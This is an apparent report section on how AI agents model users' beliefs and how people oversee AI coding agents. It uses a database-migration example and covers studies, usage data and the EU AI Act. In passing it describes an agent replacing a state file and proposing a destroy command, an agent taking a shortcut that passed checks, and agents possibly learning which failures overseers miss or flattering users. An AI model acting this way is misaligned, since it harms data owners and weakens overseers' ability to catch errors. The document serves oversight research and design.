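| Developer believes | Would want the data back | Before | Chance of approving at once | After the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
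| There is a backup | Yes | 72% | 80% | 85% |
| There is a backup | No | 8% | 90% | 11% |
| There is no backup | Yes | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| There is no backup | No | 2% | 90% | 3% |

The agent now estimates a 96% chance that the developer believes a backup exists. It also estimates an 85% chance that the developer both holds this false belief and would want the data back, which is a strong reason to warn them.

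This calculation assumes that people act sensibly on their beliefs. A developer who has stopped reading prompts would approve immediately regardless of what they believed, so every entry in the fourth column would be nearly the same and the approval would reveal almost nothing. After fifty harmless requests, an agent should treat a quick approval as very weak evidence of what the developer thinks.

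### Mutual theory of mind

While the agent forms a view of the developer, the developer also forms a view of the agent, including what it seems to think of them. Wang and Goel (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, describe this exchange using three elements. Each side has an interpretation of the other, each gives feedback through words or behaviour, and the process is mutual because each side's feedback changes the other's interpretation. They divide it into three stages:

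1. The AI constructs its interpretation of the user. The agent reads the developer's message and infers that they are counting on last night's backup.
2. The user recognises that interpretation from the AI's response. The developer reads the warning and sees what the agent thought they believed.
3. The AI revises its interpretation. The developer replies that they meant a copy they made by hand this morning, and the agent updates its estimate and confirms that it has done so.

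If the agent wrongly assumes that the developer knows about the failed backup and doesn't mention it, the second stage never happens. The developer sees no message to correct, so the mistake can last until the data is gone.

An AI can also estimate what the user thinks of it. Wang and Goel tested whether this was feasible with a virtual teaching assistant that answered questions in an online class of about 376 students for ten weeks. Every two weeks, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable it was. Wordier questions were associated with lower ratings, and more readable and more positive questions with higher ones. An agent might look for similar signs that a developer expects too much of it. But the analysis predicted the perceptions of the class as a whole, and a student can find an assistant likeable without knowing what it can do.

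The framework is useful for locating where a misunderstanding arose, but it does not predict how much people gain when an AI models them.

### Cooking burgers with an agent

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and prepare burgers against the clock. The analysis included 68 people, who each played three games with each of two agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Only one agent regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans and adjusted its work to fit. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

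| Who could send messages | Agent without a model of the person | Agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Modelling the person made no reliable difference to the score, but people felt better understood by the agent that modelled them (d = 0.34, a small to medium effect), mostly because it did tasks that complemented theirs. They also said they understood that agent slightly better.

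Teams scored lowest when the person and the agent could both send messages. Most people sent fewer than one message per game, said that messages added to their workload, and instead watched what the agent did. Some noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions.

These results provide little evidence about the missing backup. Both players could see the whole kitchen and each other's moves, so a false belief about the beef could hardly last. The agent had to predict intentions quickly, whereas a coding agent can pause while the developer reads a message. The agent may also have modelled its partner poorly. In a preliminary test with a computer-controlled partner, the agent that modelled its partner averaged 136 points, and the one that didn't averaged 115.5. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but each agent played only ten games and scores varied widely,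 so chance could easily explain the gap.

### Robots that correct false beliefs

Angelopoulos and colleagues did give people a false belief. In their online study, 110 people worked with a simulated robot to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Fog then hid the room, and the two toys changed places. People told the robot which toy to collect first, and it behaved in one of four ways:

| What the robot took into account | What it did |
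|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | Went where the person asked, explained that someone had moved the toys, and asked what to do next |
| Beliefs only | Explained that someone had moved the toys, then carried on |
| Wishes only | Went where the person asked and said it was picking up the object they had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the other place and said it was picking up the object |

People found the two robots that considered beliefs more transparent than the two that did not, meaning easier to understand and predict and closer to what they expected. Considering wishes as well as beliefs brought no reliable further gain. For trust, the only reliable difference was between the robot that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither beliefs nor wishes.

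The two more transparent robots were also the only ones that mentioned the swap. A robot that announced every change in the room, with no model of anyone's beliefs, might have done as well. To show that the modelling itself helps, researchers would need a task with so many changes that announcing all of them would overwhelm people.

People may also reject a true correction. In a follow-up, *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 98 people work with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to find coloured balls in boxes. The experimenter secretly swapped two balls while each person filled in a questionnaire. The robot tried to correct the resulting false belief for 50 people, and 42 rejected the correction. Some were suspicious of the robot or trusted the experimenter more, and several wanted an explanation of what might have happened. A developer who remembers setting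 up the backup may be just as reluctant to believe that it is missing, so the warning should link to the failed job's log.

Leaving out what people already know can make a system seem less transparent. *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that 143 people found a robot more transparent when it explained its actions, but rated it lower when its explanations took account of what they already knew. These ratings do not measure whether people made worse decisions, but they are a reason to keep the omitted details one click away.

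### Better test scores, similar conversations

Developers of language models have tried to improve the models' theory of mind directly, usually measuring it with written stories like the one in the false-belief task. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether higher scores on such tests lead to better conversations. They applied up to four techniques to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Two techniques gave the model instructions, for example to consider what the other person knows, and the other two trained it further.

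The techniques raised scores on the story tests but produced no statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations about maths, physics and moral questions, or in coding and editing. On the set of questions that included maths, the best modified version of GPT-4o scored 83.4, compared with 83.2 for the original GPT-4o. All four modified versions of Llama scored below the original Llama.

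Results were somewhat better for conversations about mental health and emotional support. Instructions raised GPT-4o's overall counselling score from 7.37 to 7.58, but further training lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct by up to 0.40 points. When 100 people ranked the models' anonymous replies during conversations about problems such as a job crisis, they showed no significant preference.

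A story test gives the model all the relevant facts and a question about someone's belief, but in a conversation the model has to detect that a belief matters. Most maths problems also have the same answer whatever the user believes. The results are therefore good evidence that story-test scores are a poor way to choose an agent, but weaker evidence that modelling the user is useless when the user is wrong about something important.

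Training on the conversation itself looks more promising. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model to draft a reply, predict how the user would respond, and revise the draft before showing it. Its accuracy on shared maths problems was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the predictions also meant that users had to write 8% fewer replies in coding tasks and 17% fewer in writing tasks. In the running example, an agent that predicts the reply "fine, we have the backup" has found the user's false belief before asking for approval.

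Prediction cannot supply facts that only the user knows. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model becomes overconfident when it revises its draft based on a guess about such facts, and that it should ask the user instead. But rewarding the model for asking more questions lowered its scores in all three kinds of task. Another language model from the same family simulated the users in these experiments, and it is probably easier to predict than a developer.

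### Users who consider what the AI knows

The user's theory of mind may matter as much as the AI's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B by 23. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when they worked alone.

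Northeastern University, where Riedl works, gives examples from the study. Some people wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

Riedl and Weidmann measured perspective-taking but did not assign it, so people who were good at it may also have differed in other ways. They partly address this by showing that the AI's answers also varied with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking. Even so, someone may write a fuller message about a problem they already understand better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites their estimate that AI brings no benefit to a user whose theory of mind is zero (−0.07). The interval, −0.84 to 0.70, is too wide to rule out a benefit.

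*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment without AI teammates, in which 145 people in 29 teams solved a problem by chat. The researchers calculated a measure of theory of mind from the messages, and it predicted how well both individuals and teams did. People struggled to use what their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages.

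A company can act on these findings without building a model of the user. Its agent could display which information it has and which it can't access, for example "I have the migration notes from 3 March. I cannot read the team chat." The developer would then need much less skill to notice what information the agent lacks.

### Understanding or imitation

Researchers disagree about what a high score on a theory-of-mind test shows. Yin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Strachan and others that found that language models' behaviour on these tests could not be distinguished from people's. Michal Kosinski has suggested that theory-of-mind abilities may emerge in a large network even though no single artificial neuron understands anything. Yin and colleagues reply that the models reproduce patterns from the many human discussions of beliefs and intentions in their training data.

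The strongest evidence that models imitate an understanding of beliefs is that a model can answer questions about beliefs and then fail to use the answers. In SimpleToM, a 2024 test, GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time when asked what a character knew, about 50% when asked what the character would do, and about 15% when asked to judge the behaviour. Someone who understood the character's belief should have done much better on the last two questions. But newer models may not show the same gap, and people also fail to apply things they know.

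Other researchers have found that language models represent different characters' beliefs internally, which is hard to explain as copying phrases. Yin and colleagues correctly reply that such representations do not prove consciousness, but a system could track beliefs and use them reliably without being conscious, so their reply does not weaken the evidence for belief tracking. They also take the kitchen study as a sign that pretending an AI has theory of mind may hinder teamwork. But the lower scores in that study occurred with two-way messages, and the agent that modelled people did no worse overall than the one that did not.

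A company choosing an agent can set much of this dispute aside and test how the agent behaves. It could run the same deletion task twice without a backup, once with a developer who believes a backup exists and once with a developer who has just said there is none. A good agent would tell the first developer that there is no backup, but wouldn't need to tell the second. The dispute still matters for untested cases, because an agent that has only learned familiar patterns may fail when the false belief is about something unusual.

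### When the model of the user is wrong or misused

Even accurate estimates of what a user knows lead to many mistakes when an agent relies on them often. If an agent leaves out 200 facts a week, each with a 95% chance that the developer already knows it, the developer will be missing about ten of them. Users may also be slow to challenge what an AI infers about them. Wang and Goel cite research in which people thought AI was better than humans at reading emotions and personality. An agent can make its assumptions easier to correct by stating the important ones, such as "I assume you are relying on last night's backup".

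To model users, a system has to collect information about them, including things they did not mean to reveal. The students in the online class asked only about routine matters such as deadlines, but their wording gave clues to how the class saw the assistant. In the kitchen game, the agent noted that the player "may not always follow the agent's suggestions". The note is harmless in a game, but an employer could read a similar note about a developer as a performance review. A company could limit the notes to the current task, let the developer read and correct them, and delete them when the task ends.

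Modelling what users want to hear can also lead to flattery. In the follow-up robot study, people trusted the robot that corrected them no more than the one that went along with their mistake, and most of those it corrected said no. Training an agent on such reactions would give it no reason to deliver unwelcome facts. Zeng and colleagues' method carries a similar risk, because the model stops revising once it predicts that the user will be satisfied. An agent could reach that point by not mentioning the failed backup. Zeng and colleagues counter this by rewarding the model mainly for the quality of the finished task, but this works only if someone can measure that quality, and a false reassurance about a backup may go unnoticed for months.

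An AI with an accurate model of someone's beliefs can choose the argument most likely to change their mind. Hellou and colleagues suggest that their robot might have convinced more people with a personal explanation, such as that it had seen the experimenter swap the balls during the questionnaire. The same technique would make a false claim more convincing. Even without it, some participants in the overreliance study described earlier gave up correct doubts when a chatbot defended its errors. None of the experiments here measured how much a model of the user's beliefs adds to that effect. When an agent needs approval for a deletion, a sensible precaution is to have the interface show every developer the facts about backups in the same words, whatever the agent has inferred about that developer.

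## How people oversee AI agents at work, and how the task can be redesigned

Showing every developer the same facts about backups helps only if developers look at them. Most of the evidence so far on what people look at comes from experiments. In 2026, researchers published usage data, interviews and fieldwork on how people oversee agents in their own jobs. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but it is much less clear how well they oversee the rest.

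### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The typical turn took about 45 seconds, but by January one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes.

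Anthropic interprets these trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic thinks the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring".

Anthropic lists several other explanations that also fit. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may simply have been changing a setting they disliked. Software is also easier to test than most other work, so the pattern may not hold in other fields.

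The data have two further weaknesses. First, interruptions could rise even if people objected no more often than before, because users who approve each action can object by rejecting a prompt, while users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt. Second, the experienced users were unusually heavy users, who may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

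People's reasons for interrupting give some idea of what they were monitoring. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. That may be reasonable, but Anthropic can't show that users' monitoring works without knowing how many harmful turns they let pass.

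The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can partly recognise its own uncertainty, but concedes that the agent may ask at the wrong moments.

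### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started the task. They listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones they could test separately.

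The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This is only limited evidence against Anthropic's idea of active monitoring, because these developers mostly gave agents small jobs that finished quickly.

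The developers did most of their checking afterwards. One read every line because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Others used shortcuts. In the table, the first column comes from the interviews, and the other two are an assessment of when each shortcut is likely to work.

| Shortcut | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the work by the plan | The agent keeps to the plan | It changes course midway, as Grigorev's agent did |
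| Treating passed tests as proof that code is correct | Someone has checked what the tests cover | The agent misunderstood the task and wrote tests with the same misunderstanding |
| Skimming the output | Errors stand out | The error looks like everything around it |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent happens to be reliable there | The developer cannot recognise its errors |

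One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted their answers more when they matched. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong 1% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 5% of the time when one is wrong in half of the cases where the other is.

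### A laboratory that audits its agents

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine analysis. The team runs the agents on fixed tasks and then examines their results and logs, without watching the agents continuously. Passi and Singh use the laboratory to illustrate three practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring live, and steering, which means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts.

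**Auditing.** One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result was within the accepted margin and would have passed an automatic check. The team discovered the mistake when they reviewed the agent's steps. Similarly, an agent moving a database could compare one table with its original and report that all the tables match.

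Reviewing every step of an agent's work takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

**Live monitoring.** The lead researcher checked another analysis with a simple plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is quick to read because the researcher knows well how flies walk, but it can't reveal every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

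**Steering.** The team debated how much to tell an agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. The team also worried that a maximal prompt would give away the solution and invalidate the test. A developer doesn't have that worry, but has to think of the important details beforehand.

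Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what matters and have real control over it. They argue that the makers of agents put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and too little into helping people understand and observe the agent. The laboratory's staff had time to examine failures because that was their job, but developers with deadlines seldom have that time.

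### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to these agents, whose repeated requests for approval also tire people until they approve things without reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a tired developer approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the agent's maker treats that approval as a sign of success, training will reward short, confident summaries, and developers will find it even easier to approve plans without thinking. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened with agents.

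The rest of Mitchell and colleagues' argument has uneven support. Experiments show that people check a system less when it is usually right, but the evidence that using AI causes lasting loss of skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The argument also relies partly on people's own accounts of losing focus.

Dhanorkar and colleagues are more sympathetic to the shortcuts, which they call "necessary adaptations". Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, as well as the laboratory report, and the two positions are closer than they sound. Both groups accept that nobody can check everything, which is true where agents write more in a week than their users could read in that time. Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would also have people review less. The important disagreement is over how well people decide for themselves what to check.

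Intervening less can be a sensible response to a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Other evidence suggests that people skip necessary checks because the checks are difficult. The developers in the interviews trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot an error. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents that its customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, and complex tasks are not always risky. Still, if people chose what to check based on risk alone, their involvement would probably not fall as tasks became more complex.

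Selective oversight is therefore most defensible when people decide in advance which actions to check, based on the harm those actions could do. It is much less defensible when they check only some actions because they are tired or don't know what to look for. A good test would follow the same developers for several months, plant errors in their agents' work, and record which errors they caught. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

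Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt to agents, and the developers who split large jobs into small ones had already adapted.

### What European law requires

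The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
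- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

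Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants defined oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risks, and called it effective only if it reduces them enough. They named four conditions for effective oversight. The examples and the comparison with Article 14 below are illustrative.

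| Condition | What it could mean for the developer | Closest part of Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing which database is live | Understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system |
| Causal power | Being able to block a deletion or restore the data | Overriding, reversing and stopping |
| Self-control | Still reading the fiftieth prompt | Awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Caring more about the data than about finishing tonight | None |

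Article 14 of the AI Act is weakest on the overseer's self-control, because being aware of a bias may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and so does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, an employer who sets high output targets gives staff a reason to approve an AI's work quickly, however well the provider has warned them about the bias.

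Article 26 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to a legal talk in Langer and colleagues' report. Private users have no such duty. A coding agent that moves a customer database would not normally count as high-risk, so the company in the running example would probably have to set its own standard.

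### The migration, redesigned

The developer, the agent and the task are the same as before, but the company now decides beforehand where it needs human attention. The table lists its main choices. "None" means that no one has published a test of that choice with people overseeing AI agents.

| Stage | Choice | Finding behind it | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | The agent cannot delete the live database or its backups | Testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands | Not a question of attention; the company can test the block itself |
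| In advance | The developer lists the duplicates before seeing the agent's list | People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first | None |
| In advance | The developer restores a backup by hand | Ten minutes of manual work improved later monitoring | None |
| Live | A few facts appear beside the code | Nuclear crews did better with information partly placed next to the equipment | None |
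| Questions | An automated check screens every action | It blocked 89% of the planted commands | Yes |
| Questions | The developer gets few questions | People miss rare targets | None |
| Questions | Each question offers a choice of actions | People recovered better from failures when they had kept part of the decision | None |
| Later | A colleague audits the method as well as the result | One fly stood in for the group | None |
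| Later | The company plants bad requests | Planted targets improved detection in a letter search | For measuring detection, yes; for improving it, none |

Two safeguards are decided in advance. The agent's account can create and copy databases but cannot delete them, and the old database stays for 30 days after the switch. The developer can therefore stop the agent at any point and still have a working copy. That copy is the "safe state", which a stop button alone would not provide if pressed halfway through a deletion. The ban on deletion also limits the harm from malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, which worry Willison more than accidents do.

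The developer writes down the three resources they believe are duplicates. The agent then makes its own list, and the interface shows any differences. Together they divide the job into copying, switching and cleaning up, with a test after each stage. The developer reviews these tests before the agent starts, because a test that checks the wrong thing can pass even if the stage has failed.

The interface shows in real time which database is serving customers, the date of the state file, how many of the planned tables have been copied, and when someone last successfully restored a backup. It reads these facts from the cloud account and the saved plan. The agent's reasoning and full log are available on request, following the layers described in the section on transparency.

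The interface also uses the idea behind the leg plot. Two lines show how many customer requests each database is answering. All requests should go to the old database before the switch and to the new one afterwards. If the old database is still answering requests when the agent begins to clean up, something is wrong. The lines would not show whether the agent had copied dates in the wrong format, so that needs a separate check.

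Software checks each action against the plan and pauses the agent to ask the developer if it tries to replace the state file, do something irreversible or depart from the plan. The agent can also ask when it is unsure, but the company doesn't rely on this. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which would be about eight in a job of 1,000 actions. A migration could easily have more, and the developer could review related ones together.

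In Grigorev's case, these rules would have paused the agent when it replaced the state file, before it proposed the destroy command. The agent would have told the developer that the new file was older than the current one and described a live platform. It would then have offered to restore the current file, continue without deleting anything, or stop until morning, and waited for an answer. One group at the Dagstuhl seminar similarly wanted remote overseers of driverless cars to see the reason for a request and the possible actions before taking over.

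The next day, a colleague who has no stake in the deadline audits the job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation because someone who benefits from approving an output has a reason not to question it. A program compares the contents of every table with the original. The colleague checks the agent's report against the log and follows every step for a few randomly chosen tables, in case the agent took a shortcut that happened to give the right result.

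Across many jobs, the company also plants harmless imitations of bad requests, varied enough that developers don't learn to look for only one kind. It needs a fair number of them, because if developers catch 15 out of 20, the true rate could still be from about 51% to 91%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to judge staff, so the company should report results only for whole teams and use those results to change the questions.

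Most of these safeguards depend on the plan being correct. If the developer wrongly lists the live database as a duplicate and the agent agrees, the interface will show no difference between their lists. The company then has to rely on the block on deletions, the lines showing customer requests, and the 30 days in which someone may notice the mistake.
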